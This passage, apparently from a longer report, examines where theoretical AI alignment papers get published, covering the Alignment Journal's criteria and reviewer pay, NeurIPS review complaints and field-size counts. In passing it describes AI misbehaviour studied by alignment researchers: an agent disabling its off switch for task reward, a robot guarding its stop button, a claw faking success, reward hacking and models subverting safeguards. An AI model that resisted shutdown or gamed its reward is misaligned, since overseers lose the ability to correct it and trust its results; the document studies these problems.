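| Traditional journals | Cover many disciplines | Slow, expensive, conservative and often unfamiliar with alignment |
| Machine learning conferences | Publish some strong alignment papers | Favour short-term capabilities over long-term understanding, with rushed and poorly motivated reviewers |
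| Workshops | Sometimes support high-quality research | Poor quality filters, high costs and no formal publication |
| Preprints and forums | Very fast, with deep scrutiny of a few papers | Little expert review for less popular work |

The objection to conferences fits some of the reviews described earlier. For example, the 2018 reviewer who wanted human participants admitted not knowing the literature on human factors. But NeurIPS accepted the paper, and the founders give no figures for theoretical papers that conferences rejected.

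The journal's proponents chose a journal over a new conference because authors can submit at any time and editors can recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields. They also argue that deadlines make reviewers careless.

### What the Journal accepts

The founders first described their test as theoretical soundness plus one question: "Does the work deepen our understanding?" The Alignment Journal now has three main criteria:

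- **Correctness:** Proofs must be true, and authors must give serious caveats a prominent place, such as the abstract.
- **Insight:** The paper must advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems. It need not be new in the strict sense, so a good synthesis can qualify.
- **Value:** For at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing to read now.

The rule about caveats could have helped with the 2021 power-seeking paper, since an editor could have asked the authors to explain the word "most" in the abstract.

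A submission to the Journal should make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem easily meets this standard. Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim, but an experimental paper usually needs some theory too. The scope also includes rigorous studies of misalignment in leading AI systems. Editors will decline most benchmark papers without review, as well as papers that justify a training method mainly by its performance. NeurIPS, by comparison, doesn't require experiments in papers submitted under its Theory type.

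The Journal also asks for negative results, including refutations of published work and formalization attempts that failed for a clear reason. It could therefore publish some of the critiques for which Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a separate conference track.

The place of philosophy is less certain. When a reader asked about very speculative philosophy, Riedel replied that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning." The scope announced in September includes moral philosophy and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". But an editor who shares Riedel's worry might prefer a routine theorem to a better argument in prose.

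### What a reviewer earns for checking an appendix

The Alignment Journal expects to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, and considers an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable. The founders compare this with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical research paper costs to produce in the United States. They offer one possible pay scale as a starting point:

- $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices
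- double that amount for an excellent review
- $100 for each week before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the "reviewer abstract", a public guide to the paper

This scale pays nothing extra for reading an appendix. A standard review of the 12-page power-seeking paper, delivered at the deadline, would earn $340. If the 32 pages of appendices counted, it would earn $980. At $340, a reviewer who spent two eight-hour days checking the proofs would make about $21 an hour, while one who skipped the proofs and finished in three hours would make about $113.

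The bonus for excellence would raise the careful reviewer's pay to $680, provided the editor could tell who had read the proofs. The founders say the page count may need adjusting for papers with long appendices. Authors could also move their proofs into the main text, but each extra page would cost the Journal at least $20 per reviewer. The founders accept that paying by length would lead editors on a budget to favour short papers.

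The proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, tried a simpler scheme for paying reviewers. Reviewers could earn $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for a reviewer abstract, at a total cost of about $850 per paper. First reports arrived promptly, perhaps because of the conference deadline, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference. The trial had no unpaid comparison group, so it provides little evidence that payment makes reviewers more careful.

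Payment could also weaken reviewers' sense of doing a favour for their field, and some government employees and foreign students may be unable to accept it. The founders say they will change or drop the scheme if it has bad effects.

### What readers learn from the reviewers

The Alignment Journal plans to publish a reviewer abstract beside the authors' own. A reviewer writes one to three paragraphs explaining the paper's contribution, its limits and who would benefit from reading it. ODYSSEY instructed reviewers to describe a deficiency explicitly instead of just calling something weak.

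One ODYSSEY paper, by Abram Demski, studies when an agent that follows a particular decision theory would choose not to modify itself. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, described the contribution as conceptual clarification. Herrmann warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic". In a reviewer abstract, such a warning helps readers decide whether to continue. A 2020 reviewer made a similar point as a criticism, calling the main result of the paper on incomplete objectives obvious.

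The authors must accept the wording of the reviewer abstract or withdraw the paper. This gives them some influence over the criticism, although the founders report very little conflict at ODYSSEY. The abstract also can't include later objections. Readers of the power-seeking paper, for example, would still have needed a link to Thorstad's critique.

Under the tentative plan, reviewers know who the authors are, and the Journal normally reveals the reviewers' names if it accepts the paper. Reviewers of a rejected paper stay anonymous, though its authors may publish the discussion. Reviewers therefore risk public embarrassment for approving a faulty proof but not for rejecting a sound one. This might encourage careful checking, but it could also lead an unsure reviewer to recommend rejection.

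The Journal will list papers under review on its website so that researchers can volunteer to review them. This could attract people like the forum reader who spent more than 40 hours on the power-seeking paper. The list will also let outsiders work out which papers never appeared in the Journal. They would not know why unless the authors published the reviews, but the record would still be fuller than the one NeurIPS provides.

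### Planned AI tools

The Alignment Journal lets authors and reviewers use AI freely. It is also developing a tool that checks submissions before review for errors that an editor can confirm from a paragraph or two. If the tool proves reliable, the journal may send flagged papers straight back to their authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism. The tool could plausibly have caught the faulty exploration schedule in the 2017 paper on interruptions, where the mistake is in one multiplication. It would be less useful for catching a poor definition, because no single passage contains the error.

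A second tool will suggest reviewers. Standard matching software relies partly on citations between papers, so it can miss the connection between two groups that study the same problem in different terms and never cite each other. The founders hope that language models will recognise such connections. This could help a theoretical alignment paper when the most closely related work is in economics or philosophy.

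The Journal may also buy AI reviews at around $30 each. Reviewers would see them only after submitting their own reports, to avoid anchoring on the AI review. A reviewer who had wrongly doubted a proof could then reconsider, but the AI review could also raise a false alarm.

### Isolation, prestige and a small field

Researchers had discussed a similar journal before. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* argued that such a journal would let authors write for alignment researchers without having to fit their work into wider machine learning research. One commenter objected that a separate journal could isolate the field further and that narrow journals do little for academic careers. Another suggested a textbook or encyclopedia, which would leave authors free to publish elsewhere.

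The 2020 reviews give some support to the isolation objection. The harshest critic of the paper on incomplete objectives responded well to a proposed link to near-term problems. A reviewer who already cared about alignment might not have needed this link, and without it other machine learning researchers would have had less reason to read the paper. However, the example the authors added could not illustrate their main theorem, so writing for a wider audience also had a drawback.

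The 2026 founders hope to reduce isolation by recruiting reviewers from neighbouring fields, which would also ease the shortage of reviewers in a community they describe as still relatively small. But an outside reviewer may ask the same questions as a conference reviewer, such as whether the model resembles any real system. A reviewer from within the field is more likely to know the authors, whose names are on the paper. The Journal plans for willing advisers to act as ombudsmen and hear complaints against editors. This should help in disputes but won't fix the shortage of reviewers within the field.

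Prestige is harder to create. The Journal will assign permanent identifiers to papers and give awards, and its advisers include Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, but a hiring committee may still value a paper there less than one at NeurIPS. Authors can publish at a conference first and then submit to the Journal, which considers substantially extended versions of conference papers.

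The Journal also depends on donations. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for its first year, with further support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and NTT Research, where Riedel works. At $3,000 per paper, reviewing 50 papers a year would cost $150,000. A reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered money and expected more prestige for papers on evaluating capabilities. Riedel replied that the risk of bias would probably outweigh the benefit.

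### Nayebi's theorems on alignment

Two papers by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi show what kind of work needs such a venue. The first treats alignment as a communication problem. A group of N agents, which can be people or AI systems, exchange messages about M objectives until their expectations differ by at most ε, with high probability. Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

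$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

This holds even if every agent is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. MN² is 12 with 3 objectives and 2 agents, and 10,000 with 100 objectives and 10 agents, so the minimum is about 830 times larger for the same ε.

Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with "all human values" is intractable. This conclusion requires the number of objectives, M, to be enormous, because doubling M in the formula only doubles the minimum. Nayebi gives the example of a separate objective for every possible state of the world. A reviewer could object, without reading the appendix, that M might be much smaller if, as *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* argues, many values follow from a few others.

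A second bound covers agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling. The work required can grow in proportion to MNeᴰ, where D is the number of states that an objective can depend on, so 10 more states multiply it by about 22,000. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward function, is inevitable in large environments. This is also a worst-case result, because it relies on rare events that the agents are unlikely to sample. In many tasks, what an agent learns in one state also applies to others, which could greatly reduce the work required.

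The other paper proposes corrigibility as a more achievable goal. The agent has five separate scores instead of one reward. In order of priority, they are for deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. No gain on a lower score can make up for a loss on a higher one. Suppose an agent could earn 100 points on its task by disabling the switch or 1 point by leaving it alone, and the switch score is 1 if the switch works and 0 otherwise. An agent that added the two scores would disable the switch, because 100 is more than 2, but Nayebi's agent would leave it alone because the switch score has priority.

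Nayebi proves that an optimal agent of this kind stays corrigible over many steps, and that the chance of failure grows only linearly with errors in learning and planning. The definition also seems to exclude the robot that satisfied the one-line Lean definition by guarding its stop button, because Nayebi's agent must preserve the switch and avoid misleading people in ways that affect access to it. Nayebi leaves open the empirical question of how well current language models could learn the five scores.

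AAAI accepted both papers for its January 2026 conference. It doesn't publish its reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether any reviewer asked for experiments, checked the proofs or questioned the step from the first bound to "all human values".

### Where else a proof-based paper can go

AAAI has run a special track on AI alignment. Reviewers in such a track are more likely to accept that the problem matters, but many of them may still do mainly empirical work.

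Learning-theory conferences, the best known of which are the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) and Algorithmic Learning Theory (ALT), offer the reverse. ALT's *Submission instructions* for its 2027 conference set no page limit and ask for all proofs, but warn that reviewers may not read past the first 12 pages. That is three pages more than NeurIPS allows for the main text, and ALT's reviewers should be more used to proofs. A reviewer there would probably have noticed the error in the 2017 exploration schedule, since researchers in the field routinely check whether such sums grow without limit.

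These reviewers may be less interested in a new model of alignment. The 2018 theorem about inferring preferences has a one-line proof, and a learning theorist might think it too slight to publish. Nayebi's communication bound resembles established work in theoretical computer science, so it would be easier to publish than the corrigibility paper, whose value depends on whether its five definitions describe safe behaviour.

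The Alignment Forum is the most accessible alternative. An EA Forum entry quotes the Alignment Forum's founders, who thought an online forum was more promising than a journal or conference because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". The detailed forum criticism of the power-seeking paper partly supports their view, but that paper attracted unusual attention, and nobody has to read a less popular one. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes self-publishing as a way for safety researchers to keep pace with new AI models, but warns that researchers may be replacing academia's problems with their own.

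Authors can post on the forum and still submit elsewhere, and the Alignment Journal even requires a public preprint. But a paper published in the Journal cannot later appear at a conference. A conference paper can move to the Journal only with substantial additions, and the Journal gives "adding proofs that were omitted from a conference paper" as an example of an insufficient addition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2021 revision, which moved the proofs into the main text, would probably not have qualified on that basis. An author who mainly wants experts to check a long proof may therefore have to submit to the Journal first and give up publishing the same work at NeurIPS.

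## What the cases share, and whether venue norms skew alignment research

The founders of the Alignment Journal believe that machine learning conferences favour short-term capabilities over long-term understanding. If they are right, reviewers may be steering alignment researchers away from theorems. NeurIPS has published 14 reviews of four theoretical alignment papers, enough for a small test of this. The reviewers objected to assumptions more often than to missing experiments. Other evidence suggests that employers and funders affect the mix of research more than reviewers do.

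### Fourteen reviews, sorted by complaint

The four papers are Hadfield-Menell et al. (2016) on cooperative games, El Mhamdi et al. (2017) on interruptions, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) on inferring preferences, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) on incomplete objectives. NeurIPS also posts the reviews of the 2018 paper. In the table, R1 means Reviewer 1 of that year's paper. A review can appear in several rows.

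| Complaint | 2016 (4 reviews) | 2017 (3) | 2018 (3) | 2020 (4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing experiments | R1 | R2 | R1 | None | 3 |
| Unrealistic or unjustified assumptions, or narrow scope | R4 | R2 | R3 | R1, R2, R3, R4 | 7 |
| Proofs in the appendix | R2, R4 | R1 | None | R1 | 4 |
| Notation or undefined terms | R1, R2, R3, R4 | R1 | R2, R3 | R1, R3 | 9 |

Only Reviewer 3's 2017 review contains none of these complaints. That reviewer's one wish was for more guidance on extending the proofs to other learning algorithms.

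The requests for experiments ranged from the 2017 reviewer's mild suggestion to the 2018 reviewer's serious objection. Three of the papers had no experiments, and only 2 of their 10 reviewers asked for any.

The count for assumptions would rise to 10 if it included milder doubts from the other three 2016 reviewers. Reviewer 1 asked about the office example, Reviewer 2 found it strange that both players know how likely each reward function is, and Reviewer 3 wanted the paper to justify its use of Nash equilibria, since a game can have several with different values.

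Notation is the most common complaint but usually a minor one. The count of notation complaints falls to 6 without the three reviews that complain only about undefined or confusing words, such as "additively separable". Only Reviewer 4 in 2016 listed undefined symbols among the reasons for a negative verdict, and even that reviewer labelled them minor. Three of the four complaints about appendices were doubts about a proof. In the fourth, a 2020 reviewer accepted the proofs but wanted them in the main text.

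Three reviewers wrote that they had raised their scores after the rebuttal, and none of them mentioned new experiments.

### What four accepted papers can show

Three requests in 14 reviews is a rate of 21%. The reviews are not a random sample of reviews of theoretical alignment papers, because reviewers of the same paper react to the same text, two of the papers share an author, and all four papers appeared at one conference. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 51%.

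NeurIPS also accepted all four papers, and looking only at accepted papers could hide a strong effect. Suppose reviewers demand experiments from 50 of 100 theoretical submissions, and the conference accepts 10% of those and 40% of the rest. It then accepts 5 papers that faced the demand and 20 that did not. The demand would appear in the reviews of only a fifth of the accepted papers, although half of all submissions had faced it and it had cut their chance of acceptance by three quarters.

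The same problem applies to complaints about assumptions, so the table can't show which complaint leads to more rejections. It does show that a request for experiments doesn't always lead to rejection, because three of the four papers received one. It also shows that NeurIPS's new protection for theory papers without experiments doesn't address the more common objection.

### Pressure to add experiments

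According to the argument that norms favour experiments, reviewers ask for experiments, and authors who expect this change what they submit or what they work on. The effect on authors could matter more, but it can't be seen in reviews.

Even if only a minority of reviewers ask for experiments, authors have reason to prepare for the request. If each of four reviewers independently had a 21% chance of asking, the chance of at least one request would be about 62%. NeurIPS's score descriptions add to the pressure by treating limited evaluation as a weakness. In 2026 the conference also told reviewers not to penalise theory papers for lacking experiments, which suggests that some had done so.

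How much harm this does depends on how authors respond. Adding a small simulation to a theorem takes a few days, and less now that AI agents can write most of the code. The simulation may even help, as it did in the 2016 paper by answering a doubt about the office example. Abandoning the theorem for a project that is easier to measure is a much bigger change. The reviews contain no sign of this, but they couldn't, because they cover only papers that were written and submitted.

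### Pressure to add mathematics

Other researchers have complained of the opposite bias. Early in Zachary Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague advised putting more equations in a paper. The colleague wasn't endorsing the practice, but thought reviewers took even hard-to-follow equations as a sign of depth. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) calls the result "mathiness", a term borrowed from the economist Paul Romer. It means mixing formal and informal claims without making clear how they are related. Vague definitions can hide problems in the theory, and technical language can make a weak argument look stronger.

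One form of mathiness is a theorem that doesn't support the paper's main claim. Jacob Steinhardt admits that he published a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with the algorithm in the same paper. A better-known example is "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", which introduced a popular method for training neural networks. The paper included a theorem about convex problems, in which the quantity to minimise is shaped like a single bowl. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem did not cover the method's main use. Other researchers later showed that the proof was also wrong.

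Lipton and Steinhardt criticize examples of mathiness but do not estimate how common it is. But in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, Nakkiran and Belkin (2022) describe a similar preference from an experimenter's perspective. They argue that leading conferences respect two kinds of work, rigorous theory and methods that perform better in practice. They say an experiment that only helps people understand how learning works fits neither, and reviewers often ask for "theoretical justification". Nakkiran and Belkin call much of their evidence folklore, though some of it is easy to check, such as their point that conferences had a subject area for theory but none for experiments of this kind. NeurIPS 2026 likewise has a contribution type for proofs but none for experiments whose purpose is understanding.

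Both complaints can be true if reviewers tend to ask for whatever a paper lacks, whether experiments or a theorem. The safest paper then has some of each, which gives authors a reason to add material that looks relevant but doesn't support the main claim. The content recommendation example in the 2020 paper comes close to this. The authors added it to show relevance, but it could not illustrate their main theorem.

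The theorems in the four NeurIPS papers are the main results, not decoration. Theoretical papers can still have what Romer called "ample room for slippage" between ordinary and formal language. Lipton and Steinhardt also warn against giving technical quantities names with suggestive everyday meanings, such as "curiosity" for a training technique, and "power" in the 2021 paper carries the same risk.

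Respect for mathematics in general may not help theoretical alignment papers much, since reviewers often value difficult proofs and these papers tend to have short ones.

### How much alignment research is theoretical?

If conferences filtered out theory, it should make up a smaller share of accepted papers than of alignment research as a whole. Three recent counts allow a rough comparison.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work on technical AI safety at each organisation. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the year's papers and blog posts by research agenda. For a 2026 forum post, researchers had a language model read the title and abstract of every paper that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 and sort the safety papers by subject.

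| Measure | Theoretical | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff, 2025 | 13 | 604 | 2.2% |
| Listed papers and posts, 2025 | 65 | 772 | 8.4% |
| Accepted safety papers, 2019 to mid-2026 | 27 | 2,328 | 1.2% |

The three rows define theory differently. The staff figure covers organisations devoted to agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason), other theoretical safety research and provably safe AI. It omits theorists in mixed groups. For example, it counts under interpretability the eight staff of Timaeus, which applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks. The 65 papers and posts are everything in the inventory's theory section, and the total of 772 leaves out the separate lists for AI companies. The figure for accepted papers covers only agent foundations, because the classification had no general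 category for theory. It therefore leaves out a paper that proves a theorem about, say, learning from human feedback.

The apparent evidence of a filter depends on which categories are compared. Theory's share of the inventory is about seven times its share of accepted papers, but the inventory also has a narrower heading for agent foundations, with 10 entries, or 1.3% of the total. If that heading is used instead, the gap almost disappears.

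AI control, an experimental subject, also has a gap of about the same size. It is the study of how to get useful work from AI systems safely even if they try to subvert the safeguards. Control accounts for 22 of the 772 items in the inventory (2.8%) but only 9 of the 2,328 accepted papers (0.4%), again a ratio of about seven. Reviewers could hardly have excluded control papers for lacking experiments. More likely, researchers in both subjects often publish outside conferences, or the language model filed some of their papers under other headings. Control's youth may also explain part of the gap, though about three quarters of the accepted safety papers date from 2025 and 2026.

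All three shares are small, and the staff figure is the most informative about causes. If only about 2% of safety researchers work at organisations devoted to theory, conferences would publish few theoretical alignment papers even if reviewers treated them fairly.

### Employers and funders

The decisions of a few organisations can change that percentage quickly. The 2025 staff estimates put the former agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at 10 people and list it as closed in 2024. Another 13 people were still working at theoretical organisations, so MIRI's change of direction removed over 40% of the combined 23. The timeline in *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) reduces agent foundations to a single event, MIRI's change of direction, although researchers continued to post preprints on it.

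Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026, may more than reverse that loss. It plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years on both theory and experiments. If a third of them were theorists, that would at least double the number of theorists in the 2025 count. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution first spoke with the funder six weeks before the grant was confirmed. The grant guarantees $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is over 1,000 times what the Alignment Journal would spend in a year on reviewing 50 papers.

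Resolution's founders blame the shortage of theory on AI companies. They write that most safety research there has "collapsed into too few total bets, most of which are purely empirical", and that urgent work on current models draws people away from other approaches. According to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving, who leads Resolution's research, thinks theory is underexplored because these companies have repeatedly succeeded by tinkering. The founders were raising money for theory, so they had an interest in calling it neglected, but they did not mention conference reviewers among the causes.

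Funding for safety research is also concentrated. In the 2026 count of accepted papers, 120 credited Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), while 10 credited the next most common philanthropic funder. A change in one funder's priorities could therefore affect the field more than a change in reviewers' instructions.

Most of the growth, however, has come from outside the specialised safety organisations. In 2019, 5 of the 9 accepted safety papers had a connection to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 accepted safety papers with available full text had one, or 16%. Presumably the newcomers learned what makes a good paper from mainstream machine learning, and many of them from its reviewers.

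This makes it hard to separate the influence of employers from that of conferences. A company that hires people with NeurIPS papers, or a funder that counts those papers, unintentionally passes on the conference's preferences. But conferences can't explain all of the demand for experiments, because an AI company with a product to release would want experiments on that product regardless of what NeurIPS rewarded.

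### What researchers believe is useful

Some alignment researchers choose experiments over theory because they expect experiments to reduce risk more. In a 2022 forum discussion, two participants disagreed about the value of empirical work, and neither complained about reviewers. One, an alignment researcher, wrote that the vast majority of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover was empirical, and was sceptical of most theoretical alignment research, with an exception for one organisation whose founder the researcher disclosed being married to. The other replied that empirical alignment work had mostly made AI more capable over the previous five years, with almost no progress on alignment.

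In a different forum discussion, a commenter argued for distrusting proofs by imagining a team whose AI system kills everyone even though its proof of safety passed an automated check. The proof treats training as continuous, but real training moves in steps. This difference can matter even in a problem as simple as minimising x², starting from x = 1. In the continuous version, x always slides towards 0. If each step instead subtracts 1.1 times the slope, which is 2x, then x goes from 1 to −1.2, then to 1.44, and keeps moving further from 0. A theorem about the continuous version would be true but useless here. The original poster replied that the theorem's assumptions would be at fault, and that researchers should test them before relying on the theorem.

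In another exchange, a theorist complained that alignment researchers neglect theorems even after a conference has accepted them. The theorist's paper, published at a leading learning theory conference, proves that a certain kind of agent, with one parameter set high enough, will not aim to kill everyone but still perform at least as well as a human mentor. The forum post about it had received 22 upvotes and one comment.

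A reader who had put another of the theorist's papers on a syllabus replied that this summary left out important conditions, such as the requirement that the agent's initial hypotheses about the world include the true one. The theorist answered that most other work relies on equally strong assumptions without stating them. The reader agreed that few people in the field had the background to follow such papers. In this case reviewers had accepted the theorem, and the lack of interest came from the people it was meant to help.

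The reader also blamed peer review, though not for favouring experiments. In the reader's view, the "standard academic failure mode" is to add assumptions that make a problem solvable but the answer much less relevant. Reviewers could encourage this without asking for an experiment.

### Which theorems reviewers prefer

Perhaps, then, venue norms affect which theorems get published more than whether theorems get published. The reviews offer some support for this. Besides the seven complaints about assumptions or scope, five reviewers called a result known, obvious or mathematically simple (Reviewers 2 and 3 in 2016, Reviewers 1 and 3 in 2018, and Reviewer 2 in 2020). Even without two less clear cases, more reviewers said this than asked for experiments.

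Some reviewers also wanted authors to use models that the reviewers already knew. In 2020, Reviewer 2 named models including the quantal response model, in which people choose better options more often but not always, and bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. In 2017, Reviewer 2 asked how the analysis could cover neural networks and a wider range of learning algorithms.

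These are useful questions, because a familiar model makes a result easier to check and to connect to other work. But they favour some alignment problems over others. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* describes a programme that fits the standard framework well. One of its questions is how to measure the difference between two reward functions. Subtracting one function's rewards from the other's doesn't work. If option *a* is worth 1 and option *b* is worth 0, multiplying both rewards by 1,000 changes the numbers a great deal, yet *a* is still the better choice. If *a* is worth only 0.001, swapping the two rewards barely changes the numbers but makes *b* the better choice. A reviewer who knows reinforcement learning can understand this problem immediately and judge whether a proposed measure solves it.

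A theorist who asks what it would mean for an agent to accept correction, or to have a goal at all, has no standard framework to start from, and so has to defend the definitions as well as the theorem. This gives reviewers more to object to.

What reviewers find familiar also changes. In 2016, a theorist could assume that reviewers cared about agents in Markov decision processes, but a similar paper today may need a paragraph explaining why they should. The agenda's author reports that people sometimes ask whether reinforcement learning is outdated compared with language models, and replies that imitation keeps a system tied to what people already know how to do, so designers who want to go further will still need something like a reward function.

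The preference for surprising results is a particular problem for papers that make an informal argument precise. Nakkiran and Belkin, who discuss the same problem for experiments, suggest that reviewers should judge only what authors claim, so a paper that aims to formalise a common intuition should not be scored lower for being unsurprising. The 2020 area chair took much the same view of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems.

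All four papers introduced a new model or definition and were still accepted, so the preference for familiar work is not absolute. But that preference explains the reviews better than a general bias against theory does. The reviews also suggest why theorists might choose a convenient model over a more relevant one even when no reviewer has told them to.

### A paper without proofs

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022) is a useful comparison because it relies on neither theorems nor new experiments. They argue that if companies train future AI systems much as they train today's, the systems could learn to deceive people for higher reward, develop goals that carry over to new situations, and seek power in pursuit of those goals. They support this with results from existing systems. For example, people trained a simulated robot claw to grasp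 a ball, and it learned to move between the ball and the camera so that it only seemed to succeed. A language model trained to follow instructions in English also followed them in French.

According to a forum essay about the paper, reviewers liked it but the chair rejected it as "too speculative". The essay does not name the venue, so readers can't check this account against the reviews. The essayist wanted the paper accepted but agreed that the argument had a gap. A system could learn a somewhat more general goal than its designers intended without that goal being broad enough to threaten civilisation.

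ICLR accepted a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues for its 2024 conference. The paper grew out of Ngo's forum post *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*. A commenter on the post believed this was the first time a major machine learning conference had accepted a general argument that misalignment could threaten humanity's survival. The paper's wording is more cautious than the post's. In the post, Ngo wrote that without substantial action, very capable systems "will likely" pursue goals that people would find very undesirable. In the ICLR abstract, he and his colleagues describe a position paper about "hypothetical" systems that "could" learn such behaviour. The public record does not show whether reviewers asked for these changes.

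This paper reportedly got good reviews twice, if ICLR's acceptance is a fair guide to the second set. If conferences insisted on experiments or proofs, it should have done worse than any of the four theoretical papers. The chair's reported objection resembles one from 2020, when Reviewer 4 disliked a model of AI systems with general abilities because no such systems existed. Both objections were that the work concerned systems nobody had built. Adding a theorem would not have answered them, and an experiment on an existing system might not have either, since someone would still have had to argue that the result applied to later systems.

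One paper is weak evidence, and luck could explain both decisions, given how often NeurIPS's paired committees disagreed. Chatbots also became widely used between the paper's first version and its acceptance, which probably made a discussion of more capable systems seem less far-fetched.

### A test using ICLR's public reviews

ICLR publishes rejected submissions and their reviews, so researchers could test these explanations much better there than with the 14 NeurIPS reviews. They could collect all alignment submissions from several years, have people label each one as mainly theoretical, mainly experimental or mixed, and record all the reviewers' requests for experiments or theory.

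If reviewers penalise theorems, theoretical submissions should be accepted less often than experimental ones, and the difference should be largest where a reviewer asked for experiments. If reviewers mainly prefer familiar models, theorems about standard reinforcement learning should do better than theorems about new definitions. If employers and funders determine the mix of theoretical and experimental work, theoretical papers should be rare among submissions but accepted at about the same rate as the rest.

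This would not detect authors who gave up on a theorem because they expected a bad review. If authors avoided writing papers that reviewers would reject, submissions would also be rare and accepted at a normal rate. To find these authors, researchers would have to ask people what they decided not to write, and why.
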